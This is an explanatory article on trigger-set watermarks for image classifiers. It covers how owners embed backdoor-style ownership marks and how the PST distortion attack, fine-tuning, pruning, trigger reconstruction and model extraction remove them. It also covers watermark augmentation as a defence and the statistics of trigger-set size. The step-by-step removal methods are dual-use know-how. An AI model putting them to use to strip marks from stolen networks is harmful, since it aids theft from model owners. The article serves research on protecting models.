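# Watermark augmentation: redundant ownership marks in neural networks and their resistance to removal

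## How is a network watermarked, and how is the mark removed?

A neural network watermark is a hidden feature that an owner builds into a network to recognise copies of it later. Training a good network takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing, but a thief needs only a copy of its weights, the numbers set by training, to run it as their own service.

The most widely studied watermarks are secret inputs that the owner trains the network to label incorrectly. For example, the owner of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, including cats and trucks, might paste a small white square onto photographs of cats and train the network to label them "truck". A network that somebody else trained would almost always label them "cat". If a rival's service labels most of a hundred such pictures "truck", the owner has evidence that the rival is running a copy.

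The picture with the square is a trigger, and "truck" is its chosen label. All of a watermark's triggers and their chosen labels make up its trigger set. A thief who suspects a watermark will try to stop the network from giving the chosen labels while preserving its ability to sort ordinary photographs. One defence is watermark augmentation, in which the owner also trains the network on altered copies of each trigger. It is one of a group of methods that rely on redundancy, which means having more ownership marks than necessary.

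### Generating, embedding, verifying

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, the paper that proposed watermark augmentation, define a trigger-set watermark by three procedures:

1. Generate. The owner produces n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ is a secret input and yᵢ its chosen label.
2. Embed. The owner trains the network until it returns yᵢ for every xᵢ.
3. Verify. The owner sends x₁, …, xₙ to a suspect model g and counts the chosen labels that come back.

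Two numbers describe any model g. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly, and watermark accuracy is the share of triggers on which it gives the chosen label:

C(g) = Pr[g(x) = y], for an ordinary test input x with true label y

W(g) = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

The owner declares g a copy if W(g) exceeds the decision threshold τ. This threshold must be higher than the score an unrelated model would reach by chance, which is about 10% when the owner draws the labels at random from ten classes. Guo and colleagues mostly set τ at 20% for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 10% for its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, calculate that with 50 triggers and ten classes, requiring at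 least 11 matches keeps the risk of a false accusation below 1%.

To embed the watermark, the owner mixes the triggers into the ordinary training data and trains the network as usual, so it learns both. Large networks can memorise these few exceptions because they have far more weights than their task requires. Anyone can query a finished model on arbitrary pictures, record the answers and later present them as their own watermark. Poursiami and colleagues therefore have the owner deposit a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, such as a time-stamped hash of the secret key behind it, before releasing the model.

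### Kinds of trigger, kinds of label

Guo and colleagues sort triggers into three types. Perturbation triggers are ordinary images with changes too slight to notice. Pattern triggers are ordinary images with something visible added, such as a patch or the word "TEXT". Out-of-distribution triggers are images unrelated to the network's task, such as abstract art shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles.

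Frontier stitching, the best-known perturbation scheme, is an exception because it trains the network to give correct answers rather than odd ones. *SoK*, a large comparison of watermarks and attacks (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), describes the method. The owner alters images so that about half of them fool the unmarked network, then trains the network to give the true label for all of them. An independently trained model may also label many of these images correctly, so the threshold must be much higher. Guo and colleagues use 60%.

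A fixed-class watermark gives every trigger the same chosen label, so that every picture with the white square is labelled "truck", for example, while a non-fixed-class watermark gives each trigger its own label. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, note that a logo or noise pattern tied to one class, as is typically used in the first type, also works on images that the owner never used in training. The second type typically uses a set of abstract pictures with assorted labels, and works only on those pictures. A fixed-class watermark therefore lets owners make as many triggers as they want, but it also leaves a single general rule in the network for an attacker to find.

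Some watermarks use no triggers and store a message in the model's weights. To read it, the owner must see the suspect model's weights, which a thief who runs the model behind a web service will not show. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, expect such access only once the case is in court, and *T2S* (2026) sets weight marks aside for much the same reason. Other marks can be read from the model's answers, so the owner only needs to be able to send queries. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes these marks as generally less robust, because a thief can tamper with the outputs or reconstruct the triggers.

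### The first schemes

The earliest watermark for neural networks was read from the weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, took one layer of an image classifier, averaged its filters into a single list of weights w, and chose a secret matrix X. Bit j of the message is 1 if the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. During training, an extra penalty pushes each sum toward the side of zero that gives the correct bit of the owner's message. When the entries of X are random, every bit depends on every weight in w. A network carrying a 256-bit message had a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network, and removing 65% of the parameters erased none of the message.

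A year later Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the network's outputs instead of its weights. They adapted the method from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to misclassify certain inputs. Their trigger set consisted of 100 abstract images with random labels; one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile". They added two triggers to each batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, the marked network gave the assigned label for 100% of the triggers, compared with 7% for an unmarked network. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% for the unmarked network. The mark withstood further training better when the owner embedded it from the start than when they added it to an already trained network.

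In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), Molloy, Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: images with added content such as text, images with added noise, and unrelated images. They identified every remotely deployed copy in their tests and reported that the marks resisted fine-tuning and pruning. By 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues had removed both groups' marks using only public data, without knowing the triggers, the training data or the weights.

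### Five ways to remove a mark

Fine-tuning continues the training of the stolen network on ordinary images. These include no triggers, so nothing in the training preserves the answer "truck" as the weights change. The thief needs the weights, a moderate supply of images and a small part of the original training time. Lee and colleagues used half of a test set, plus pictures from another collection that the stolen network had labelled, and trained for ten passes. Watermark accuracy stayed above 92% on all five datasets for unrelated-image triggers, but fell to 11% or less for DeepSigns, which picks inputs that activate rarely used regions of the network. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, found that even when a mark seemed gone, retraining on the original clean data, without any triggers, could restore watermark accuracy, in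 some cases to 100%, provided that fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far.

In pruning, an attacker sets some weights or whole neurons to zero, hoping that the memorised exceptions sit in parts that ordinary images hardly use. This requires access to the weights, but little data or computing. A refined version removes the neurons that barely activate on ordinary images, then repairs the damage with fine-tuning. According to Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, plain pruning defeats the mark only after cutting so much that the network loses an unacceptable share of its accuracy.

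Trigger reconstruction with unlearning is more targeted. The attacker searches for a small patch that makes the network label pictures of many different things "truck". The search need not recover the exact white square. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *SEW* that networks generalise, so many inputs similar to the real trigger also produce the chosen label. These inputs are called approximate triggers. The attacker then trains the network to give correct labels for pictures with the patch, and the response to the real square tends to disappear too. The attacker needs access to the weights and a moderate amount of computing. Older versions also needed original training data and worked only on fixed-class marks with one fixed pattern. Dehydra, an attack by Lu and colleagues, largely avoids these limits.

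In model extraction, the thief sends ordinary images to the stolen network and trains a new network on its answers, without changing the stolen one. Since the queries contain no triggers, the new network seldom learns the labels the owner chose for them. Extraction requires only query access, but it takes a lot of data and computing. Lukas and colleagues needed at least 20,000 images to copy a CIFAR-10 model from scratch, or about 5,000 if they started from a network already trained on something else. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they needed at least 500,000. Qiu and colleagues leave extraction out of their tests, arguing that anyone with such resources would more likely train their own model. Poursiami and colleagues found, however, that extraction removed the mark from every family of model they tried, including ordinary neural networks.

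Input preprocessing changes the queries and can leave the weights untouched. The thief's service blurs, crops, rotates or compresses every picture before passing it to the network, as *ComMark* (2025) describes, which smudges or displaces the white square. The thief must hold the model and control the service, but needs no data or training. Each query takes a little more computing, and clean accuracy falls somewhat because ordinary pictures are distorted too. Simple distortions are unreliable when used alone. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, blurring defeated the abstract-image and noise marks on CIFAR-10 but neither on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues' attack, PST, combines stronger distortions with a short fine-tuning that adapts the network to them.

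### When a removal counts as a success

Setting every weight to zero would erase any watermark and leave the thief with nothing worth stealing. A removal attack therefore has to meet three conditions together. If f is the stolen network and g is what the thief ends up with, then:

- W(g) falls below τ;
- C(f) − C(g) stays small, at most five percentage points in Lukas and colleagues' tests;
- producing g costs much less than training a comparable network from nothing, since otherwise, as Guo and colleagues note, the thief has no motive to steal.

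Whether a watermark counts as removed depends heavily on the threshold τ, so a removal rate means little unless τ is reported with it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 55 watermarked models and counted 19 successful removals with a threshold of 10%, but 36 with a threshold of 80%.

Removal depends just as much on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows which watermarking scheme the owner used, but not the triggers themselves. Lee and colleagues had such an attacker generate imitation triggers in the style of the scheme, then fine-tune the network to answer them differently. On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy on the noise triggers was 99% after ordinary fine-tuning but 4% after the adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks broke all eleven schemes in the study. Lukas and colleagues tested a partly different set of eleven schemes and also found that none survived every attack, although no single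 attack removed every mark.

### Four forms of redundancy

An owner who expects such attacks can add surplus marks in four ways. The cat image with the white square, labelled "truck", shows how they differ.

- Altered copies. The owner rotates, shears or otherwise distorts the marked picture and trains the network to label every version "truck". This is watermark augmentation, and its first purpose is to keep the trigger working when a thief distorts the queries.
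- More triggers. The owner puts the square on hundreds of further photographs. A larger set lets a smaller share of matches count as evidence, so more of the mark can decay before verification fails.
- Further watermarks. The owner keeps the square and adds a mark of another kind, perhaps an abstract picture labelled "ship" or a message in the weights. An attack that finds the square may miss the other.
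- Repetition across the weights. The picture and its label stay as they are, but the owner spreads what produces the answer over more of the network. Ngo and colleagues describe a scheme, ROWBACK, that keeps changing which layers may learn during training, so that all of them carry part of the mark. Uchida and colleagues' random matrix does something similar for a message in the weights.

Adi and colleagues warned that a network has a limited capacity for backdoors, and that an owner who keeps adding them will eventually damage the network's accuracy.

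## What is watermark augmentation, and what did its first test show?

Watermark augmentation began as a defence against one attack. When Guo and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2020, the abstract described only the attack, which distorts every query so that a stolen network no longer responds to the owner's triggers. The version they presented at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2021 adds the defence. While embedding the watermark, the owner also distorts the triggers and trains the network to still give them the chosen labels. Because the defence borrows so much from the attack, this section explains the attack first.

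### Why distortion hurts triggers more than ordinary pictures

Guo and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on every type of trigger, take little computation, and not require the thief to know the watermarking scheme or have access to the training images, or even to images of the same kind. They argue that each earlier attack failed at least one of these requirements. One required knowing the type of watermark to set its fine-tuning parameters, and another could not handle out-of-distribution triggers. Their own attack does require access to the model's weights.

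The attack exploits a difference in robustness. A network learns to recognise cats from thousands of different pictures, so it still recognises a slightly tilted or blurred one. It learns to label a cat with a white square as a truck from a few fixed pictures, even though everything else in them indicates a cat. Guo and colleagues reason that such a memory may be fragile because the chosen label has to differ from the true one. A distortion of the right strength should then change the network's answer to the trigger without changing its answer to an ordinary cat.

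This reasoning fits patch and text triggers best, because an abstract picture has no true class for its label to contradict, and frontier stitching gives its triggers their true labels. Stitched triggers are fragile instead because they lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the pixels can change the predicted class.

Pattern triggers come from backdoor attacks, and research on those attacks had already measured how much small changes to a trigger weaken the response. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 to respond to a three-by-three-pixel square in a fixed place. Moving the square by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the picture's width, cut the share of marked pictures that produced the attacker's label from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square also weakened the response,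 while brightening it made little difference.

Some distortions barely affected the trigger. Li and colleagues added random noise until a network's clean accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 36.4%, and the square still worked every time. Changing hue, contrast, brightness or saturation had little effect either. Shifting or resizing the picture was much more effective against the trigger, probably because it changes the trigger's position as well as its appearance. An attacker who wants to preserve clean accuracy should therefore use these changes instead of altering colours.

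Li and colleagues also traced which internal units contributed most to each answer. In an ordinary backdoored network, these units were nearly the same for an unmarked picture and for a marked picture that had been shrunk and shifted. The learned response was still in the weights, but the distorted trigger did not activate it. An owner who can make the network detect distorted triggers therefore does not need to strengthen the learned response.

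### The PST attack, step by step

Guo and colleagues call their preprocessing function PST, short for pattern embedding and spatial-level transformation. It works as follows on the cat picture with the white square.

1. Enlarge the picture. PST computes each new pixel from a block of four by four neighbours, a method known as bicubic interpolation. This blends the edges of the square into the cat. Simpler methods leave more visible artefacts, which would cost clean accuracy.
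2. Filter a grid of lines. PST picks rows and columns at random, with a fixed interval v between them, and replaces every pixel on those lines with the median of its neighbours. A larger v means fewer lines and a fainter pattern.
3. Apply a random affine transformation, which keeps straight lines straight. Rotations and shifts are examples. The pixel at position (i, j) moves to A·(i, j, 1), where A is a matrix of two rows and three columns. For a horizontal shift, this adds the same random number φ to one coordinate of every pixel, with |φ| ≤ γ.
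4. Apply a random elastic distortion, which bends straight lines. PST draws a random displacement for every pixel, smooths these displacements so that neighbours move together, and scales them so that no pixel moves farther than γ.
5. Shrink the picture back to the size the network expects.

The bound γ controls the strength of both spatial steps. Raising it does more damage to triggers and also to ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues added the spatial steps because filtering acts on slight perturbations but cannot remove something as large as a patch.

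Distorted pictures are harder to classify, so the thief first adapts the network to them. The thief collects unlabelled images from any source, distorts each one with PST, and lets the stolen network f label the distorted version. Writing x′ for a collected image and g for the PST function, the thief then fine-tunes the network for a few passes on the pairs

(g(x′), f(g(x′))).

This fine-tuning adjusts the network to the noise and distortion that PST introduces. The collected images contain no triggers, so the network learns to handle them only on ordinary content. The thief then runs the fine-tuned network in a service that applies g to every query.

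*DeepSweep* (2020), by some of the same researchers, uses the same two-stage design to disable backdoors and measures what each stage contributes. Its six distortions, which closely resemble PST's, are three variants of a median filter, a random affine transformation, random shrinking with padding, and a lens-like distortion. On CIFAR-10, before any treatment, a nearly invisible trigger worked 98.5% of the time on a network with 90% clean accuracy.

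| Treatment | Trigger success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 90% |
| Distort the queries only | 42% | 61% |
| Fine-tune on distorted images only | 39% | 78.5% |
| Both | 20.5% | 79% |

Distorting the queries without first fine-tuning the network ruined its accuracy. Fine-tuning recovered most of that loss and also weakened the trigger considerably. A lighter set of three distortions at query time did slightly better still, with 18% trigger success and 81% clean accuracy. In this case, at least, fine-tuning helped remove the mark as well as restore accuracy.

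### How the owner augments the triggers

Training on altered pictures is an old way of making classifiers more reliable. Guo and colleagues apply it to the triggers. The owner picks a type of transformation T, such as rotation, and then does the following at each training step:

1. Draw a strength s at random, for example an angle.
2. Transform every trigger xᵢ with that strength to get a copy T_s(xᵢ).
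3. Train on the ordinary images together with the original triggers and their copies, giving each copy the same chosen label yᵢ as its original.

With ℓ for the usual penalty on a wrong answer, the owner in effect minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(T_s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ],

where the first sum runs over the ordinary images. Since s changes from step to step, the network meets each trigger in many versions over the whole of training. The originals stay in the mix because a thief may not distort queries at all, and the mark has to work in that case too.

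Augmentation does not change verification. The owner still sends only the n original triggers, and the thief's preprocessing produces the distorted versions. The copies therefore add no evidence of their own and can only help more of the original triggers survive. The owner can keep the same decision threshold without raising the risk of a false accusation.

Li and colleagues had proposed nearly the same procedure in April 2020, for attackers who want their backdoors to survive preprocessing. They flipped the marked training pictures at random, shrank them by up to four pixels, and padded them back to full size with a black border in a random position. Training on every possible variant would take too much computing, so they drew one random variant of each picture each time. They then tested three backdoors on networks whose users shrank every input by four pixels and padded it. The first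 trigger was a solid square, the second a translucent square, and the third a faint symmetrical pattern placed only on pictures that already belonged to the attacker's class. With a type of network called ResNet-34, the triggers succeeded at these rates:

| Trigger | Ordinary training, inputs untouched | Ordinary training, inputs shrunk | Training on transformed triggers, inputs shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
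| Solid square | 100.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| Translucent square | 100.0% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Faint pattern | 98.7% | 4.8% | 98.7% |

The recovery is almost complete, but these attackers had far more marked pictures than the owner of a typical watermark. Li and colleagues put the solid square on a quarter of all training pictures, while Guo and colleagues used 100 triggers alongside a training set of 50,000 images. The faint pattern appeared on fewer pictures than the square, and the method reduced its success on untouched inputs from 95.6% to 86.0% in VGG-19, another type of network. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the shortage of marked pictures, since a trigger that varies more needs more examples. It was therefore unclear whether 100 triggers would be enough.

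### The first test

Guo and colleagues tested ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made 100 triggers of each of four types: images altered by frontier stitching, images with a patch, images with text, and out-of-distribution images. For the defence, they compared three transformations: ShearX, which slants the image sideways; Rotate, which turns it; and PST itself. They then passed the triggers through PST and counted how many still produced the chosen label.

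For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 20%, the results were:

| Augmentation during embedding | Watermark accuracy under PST | Does the owner's claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | No |
| ShearX | 0.84 | Yes |
| Rotate | 0.23 | Yes, narrowly |
| PST | 1.00 | Yes |

Without augmentation, PST reduced the network's recognition of the triggers to chance level for ten classes, but with PST augmentation the network recognised every trigger. A hundred triggers are evidently enough for a network to learn to recognise them across the full range of PST's random distortions.

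Rotate passed narrowly, with 23 matches from 100 triggers when the owner needs at least 21. PST draws new random distortions for every query, so the count will vary between tests. If each trigger had an independent 23% chance of surviving, the ownership claim would fail in slightly more than one in four repeat tests. On text triggers for CIFAR-10, Rotate did not reach the threshold.

Rotate trains the network on rotation, one of the affine transformations that PST can use in its attack. This was not enough for text triggers and barely enough for patches. ShearX, also an affine transformation, did far better on patches. An owner choosing between the two before seeing the attack would have had no obvious reason to prefer ShearX.

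The different thresholds also affect how many results count as rescues. A watermark accuracy of 50% would be ample to prove ownership with a patch trigger, but not with a stitched trigger, which has a threshold of 60%. For the other trigger types on CIFAR-100, the threshold is only 10%. Unaugmented patch triggers on CIFAR-100 stayed above that threshold after preprocessing with PST alone, so the owner could have proved ownership without any defence, and augmentation could only widen the margin.

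### Fine-tuning and clean accuracy

The results for augmented watermarks appear to cover only PST's preprocessing, without the fine-tuning that completes the attack. This omission is important because in *DeepSweep*, fine-tuning on distorted images caused most of the drop in the nearly invisible trigger's effectiveness, before any queries were distorted. Augmentation prepares a network to recognise distorted triggers, but it does nothing directly to stop later training from weakening the network's response to them.

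The added effect of fine-tuning probably depends on the type of trigger. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning erased some marks but left unrelated-image triggers largely intact. In *DeepSweep*, the success rate of another trigger, a logo-like pattern on photographs of faces, fell from 100% to zero after fine-tuning alone, but a square on the same photographs still worked every time. The score of 1.00 for PST augmentation shows that preprocessing no longer hides the triggers, but it doesn't show how many would survive preprocessing and fine-tuning together.

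Guo and colleagues report the augmented networks' clean accuracy only on preprocessed inputs. With patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it falls from 0.85 without augmentation to 0.79 with it. These are the accuracies a thief's customers would get if the thief distorted every query and skipped the fine-tuning. The owner's customers send undistorted pictures, so these figures don't show how augmentation affects them.

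The six-point fall may have occurred because the network began to treat the distortion itself as a trigger. If an owner distorts only the triggers during training and labels every trigger "truck", the network can learn to classify warped, filtered pictures as trucks, whether or not they contain a white square. Watermark accuracy under PST would then be very high, but the network would also label more ordinary pictures as trucks after they had passed through PST.

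Shrinking and padding a picture leaves black edges, and a network might learn to respond to those edges instead of the square. To rule this out, Li and colleagues applied the same random transformations to the unmarked training pictures when they compared ordinary and transformed triggers. The triggers still worked at nearly their full rate, so the gain in that experiment came from recognizing the trigger. The same control would show whether this is also true of watermark augmentation. It might also protect clean accuracy on distorted inputs, though that would partly help the thief, whose service depends on that accuracy.

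*Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (2022) presents a related method. It processes normal training images with the attack the watermark is meant to resist, at preset strengths, and adds the results to the training set. It also assigns all triggers to a single new class instead of an existing one.

### How destructive is PST without augmentation?

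How much augmentation helps depends on how badly PST damages a mark without it. A later test found much milder damage than the score of 0.09, which suggests complete destruction. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) applies PST, with Guo and colleagues' parameters, to a watermark for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant, the owner, uses a secret key to generate small patches and embeds 100 marked images, ten for each class. Verification uses 1,000 images made with the same key, so the network must have learned the patches and not just the particular pictures.

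The researchers attacked twelve models with unaugmented watermarks, one for each combination of two network types, two datasets and three ways of dividing the data among participants. Watermark accuracy after PST ranged from 61% to 99% and fell below 75% in only three models. Unmarked models never scored above 11%, so the owner could have identified all twelve with a threshold of 20%.

The size of the patch made a large difference. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with the data divided evenly among participants, watermark accuracy after PST was:

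| Network and dataset | 8×8 patches | 5×5 patches | 2×2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 85% | 95% | 68% |
| VGG, MNIST | 99% | 80% | 54% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 69% | 41% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 78% | 53% |

*Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* attributes the weakness of the smallest patches to the median filter and the affine transformations. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. This leaves the inside of a large white square unchanged, but it can erase a square two pixels wide, because every pixel in it borders the background. Networks also had to memorise such small patches more closely, which made the marks less stable under fine-tuning.

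These scores come from different networks, patches and training methods than the earlier 0.09, so they do not contradict it. The PST results also omit the clean accuracy of the attacked models, so it is unknown how much accuracy the thief lost. Still, the scores suggest that an owner can get part of the benefit of augmentation by choosing a larger pattern and teaching the network the pattern itself instead of a fixed set of pictures.

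The choice of attack matters in the same way. *ChainMarks* (2025) describes preprocessing attacks that include JPEG compression, smoothing, and quantization, which rounds pixel values to a few levels. All of these change pixel values without moving the pixels. Noise and recolouring had little effect on Li and colleagues' triggers, so a watermark that survives such operations may still fail when a thief shifts and warps the images.

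### When the thief uses a different distortion

The best result in the first test, 1.00, came when the owner had trained on the same transformation the attacker used. The results for ShearX and Rotate are closer to what a real owner would face, because the owner must embed the watermark before releasing the network, and the thief chooses a distortion afterwards. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) note in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a trigger is easy to adapt if its maker knows which transformations the other side will use, but the maker usually doesn't. They suggest training on a set of common transformations as an approximation.

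The approximation has to be close in strength as well as type. Li and colleagues trained networks on triggers shrunk by up to four pixels, then varied how much they shrank the inputs. The triggers kept working at high rates up to four pixels, but their success dropped steeply beyond that. Training therefore gave little protection against stronger distortion of the same type.

Owners can respond by training on stronger distortions than they expect. When Li and colleagues kept the inputs shrunk by four pixels and raised the training limit above four, both square triggers stayed near 100%, but the rate for the faint pattern, which had fewer training examples, began to fall. Stronger augmentation is therefore safe only with enough triggers, and an owner with 100 can strengthen it less than an attacker who has marked a quarter of the training set.

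Thieves can distort inputs only so far, because strong distortions also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Shrinking inputs by four pixels lowered the clean accuracy of Li and colleagues' two networks by two to five percentage points in most cases. If the owner covers every distortion that a network can tolerate, a thief who goes further will ruin the service. However, a thief can fine-tune the network on distorted pictures so that it tolerates harsher ones, and the owner has to guess how much harsher.

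There is some evidence that augmentation also helps with distortions that were not simulated exactly in training. Li and colleagues printed marked pictures and photographed them from different distances. Networks trained on transformed triggers gave the attacker's label for every photograph shown, while those trained on fixed triggers gave the true label. However, changing the camera's distance mostly changes the trigger's size and position, and the shrinking and padding had already covered similar changes.

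Distortions of a type that PST does not include are a harder case. *Free Fine-tuning* (2022) describes a later attack that changes the apparent lighting of a picture while keeping it natural-looking, and rates it the most effective method at the time for disrupting triggers. Simple brightness changes have little effect on square triggers, but that doesn't show that the triggers would survive relighting, because the relighting attack shapes its changes to mask them. Testing a PST-augmented network against relighting would show whether augmentation teaches a network to recognise triggers in general or only under the distortions used in training.

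Randomness alone will not stop an owner from training a trigger to survive a thief's distortions. The owner needs to know only the range from which the thief will draw a distortion, not which one will be drawn. *DeepSweep* argues that designing such a trigger would be difficult because its distortions are random and their effect on a given picture is unpredictable, but it does not test this claim, and evidence elsewhere points the other way. PST is also random, and training on random draws from it preserved every patch trigger on CIFAR-10. *DeepSweep*'s other suggestion, to keep several different sets of distortions and pick one at random for each query, is more threatening to the owner. The owner would then have to train on all the sets, and any set left out would lower watermark accuracy on the queries that used it.

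Guo and colleagues leave open the question of adaptive attacks on augmented watermarks, and independent tests of the defence appear to be lacking, but the basic idea has spread. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023), which hides a mark in the images a network produces, describes training on preprocessed images as a common strategy. Its training passes marked images through an "attack layer" of simulated preprocessing so that the owner can still extract the mark afterwards. The owner still has to choose which attacks to simulate, so a thief can look for a distortion the owner probably did not simulate. A thief can also leave the queries alone and attack the weights. Lee and colleagues' adaptive attacker did this by training a separate image generator for each label to produce imitation triggers.

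## Do more triggers make the mark harder to erase?

An owner can also embed more triggers, rather than altered copies of the same ones, for example by putting the white square on 400 photographs instead of 100. If the triggers are independent of one another, basic statistics shows that a larger set can prove ownership with a smaller share of its triggers surviving. There is little evidence that a larger set also makes each trigger harder to erase, and in most experiments that varied the number of triggers, it made each one easier to erase.

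### How many matches prove a claim

Suppose an unrelated model gives the chosen label for each trigger with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others. The Chernoff bound limits how often a count of independent chance events lands far above its average. With n triggers, the probability that the unrelated model matches a share a or more of them is at most

exp(−n·D), where D = a·ln(a/p) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

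For a 20% match, D is about 0.0444, so the bound is about 1.2% for 100 triggers and about 2 in 100 million for 400. The bound is conservative, since the exact probability for 100 triggers is about 0.2%.

The owner can also keep the risk at about 1.2% and accept a smaller surviving share:

| Triggers | Matches needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 400 | 59 | 14.8% |
| 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

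As the number of triggers grows, the share needed approaches 10% but never reaches it, so an attack that pushes watermark accuracy down to chance defeats a set of any size.

An owner can guarantee independence by drawing each trigger's label at random. With ten classes, a random label has a one in ten chance of matching whatever label an unrelated network gives an abstract picture, regardless of the labels drawn for the other pictures. This holds however similar the pictures are.

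Language models have many more possible answers than a ten-class image classifier, so a single match can be enough to identify a mark. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) applies a rule from an earlier scheme, Instructional Fingerprint, which counts a model as marked if at least one of eight responses exactly matches a fixed text. With ten image classes and eight independent tries, the same rule would wrongly count 57% of unmarked models as marked. The rule is defensible for language models only because they almost never produce a particular long text by accident.

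### When a large set counts as a small one

An owner who has embedded ten versions of each of 100 triggers could send all 1,000 pictures to a suspect model and count the matches. This looks like 1,000 tests, but an unrelated network that happens to label one cat with a square "truck" will probably label a tilted version "truck" as well. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size:

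nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of triggers, m the number of versions of each, and r the correlation between the matches of two versions of the same trigger. The 1,000 pictures count as 1,000 independent ones if r is 0, about 110 if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 1. If the owner drew the labels at random from ten classes, r = 0.9 means that an unrelated network gives two versions of a trigger the same answer about 91% of the time, which is plausible for a slight rotation.

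The correction greatly weakens the evidence. A 20% match has a Chernoff bound of about 5 in 10²⁰ on 1,000 independent triggers, but about 0.8% on 110. This comparison is a rough guide, because the formula corrects the variance of the count but not the exact shape of its tail. Further copies hardly help, because at this correlation 100 triggers and their copies can never count as more than 111 independent triggers, however many copies the owner makes.

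Fixed-class triggers have a similar problem even when every photograph is different. The owner chooses one label for the whole set, so a lucky or unlucky choice affects every trigger. If the label is "truck" and an unrelated network tends to associate bright squares with trucks, it will match many triggers at once. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two triggers, 100 triggers are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 400 to about 19.

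A calculation that assumes independence would miss this, so researchers measure how often independently trained models match. Lukas and colleagues tested each trigger set on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, and used the results to set a threshold for each scheme. This measurement also covers frontier stitching, where the number of accidental matches depends on whether images altered to fool one network also fool others. Even if none of 30 models passes the threshold, the true rate of false accusations could be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. A stricter guarantee requires an assumption about how the rare high scores are distributed.

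A threshold measured for one scheme may be unsafe for another. *ChainMarks* allows a one-in-ten-million chance that someone could succeed by guessing triggers for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It concludes from the measured distribution of matches that 14 matches in 100 are enough. If each trigger had a 10% chance of matching, an unrelated model would get 14 or more about one time in eight. The chance per trigger would have to be no more than about 2% for a threshold of 14 to meet the one-in-ten-million limit.

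### Twice as many triggers, thirteen more survivors

Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, varied the size of the trigger set. They wanted a watermark that survives model extraction, which ordinary triggers seldom survive. When they mislabelled randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, the extracted network gave none of the false labels.

Their method, MAT, uses pictures that show features of two classes, which they call multi-view data. Their example is a horse with a dog's colouring. If the owner labels it "dog", the network learns to associate that colouring with dogs. The thief's own pictures include real dogs of the same colour, and the stolen network classifies them as dogs partly because of their colour. A new network trained on these outputs learns the same cue and applies it to the horse, which was not in its training data.

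MAT finds and uses such pictures as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network and, for each training picture, subtract the score of the true class from the highest score of any other class.
2. Choose the pictures with the largest differences, which are the ones the network comes closest to misclassifying.
3. Label each of them with the runner-up class.
4. Train the final network on these triggers and the remaining pictures, with an extra penalty that pulls each trigger's internal features toward the average for its new class.

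With 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, 74% survived extraction when the thief could see the network's full probabilities, and 56% when the thief saw only the predicted label. The researchers then tried sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 triggers. Doubling the set from 100 to 200 raised the number that survived only from 75 to 88. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

Li, Maharana and Guo attribute this to a shortage of suitable images. Few images in a dataset show features of two classes, and the first hundred triggers use up the most ambiguous ones. The next hundred are less ambiguous, so their new labels match their content less well, and a thief's queries are less likely to transfer those labels to the copied model. The larger set had only 13 more surviving triggers, close to the ten expected by chance from 100 triggers and ten classes.

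The larger set provided slightly weaker proof. With p = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is about exp(−119) for 75 matches in 100 and exp(−77) for 88 in 200. Either would be enough to prove ownership, so the extra triggers made no practical difference to the owner. The choice of pictures mattered far more than their number. When the researchers picked 100 pictures at random and kept the rest of the method, 12% survived instead of 74%.

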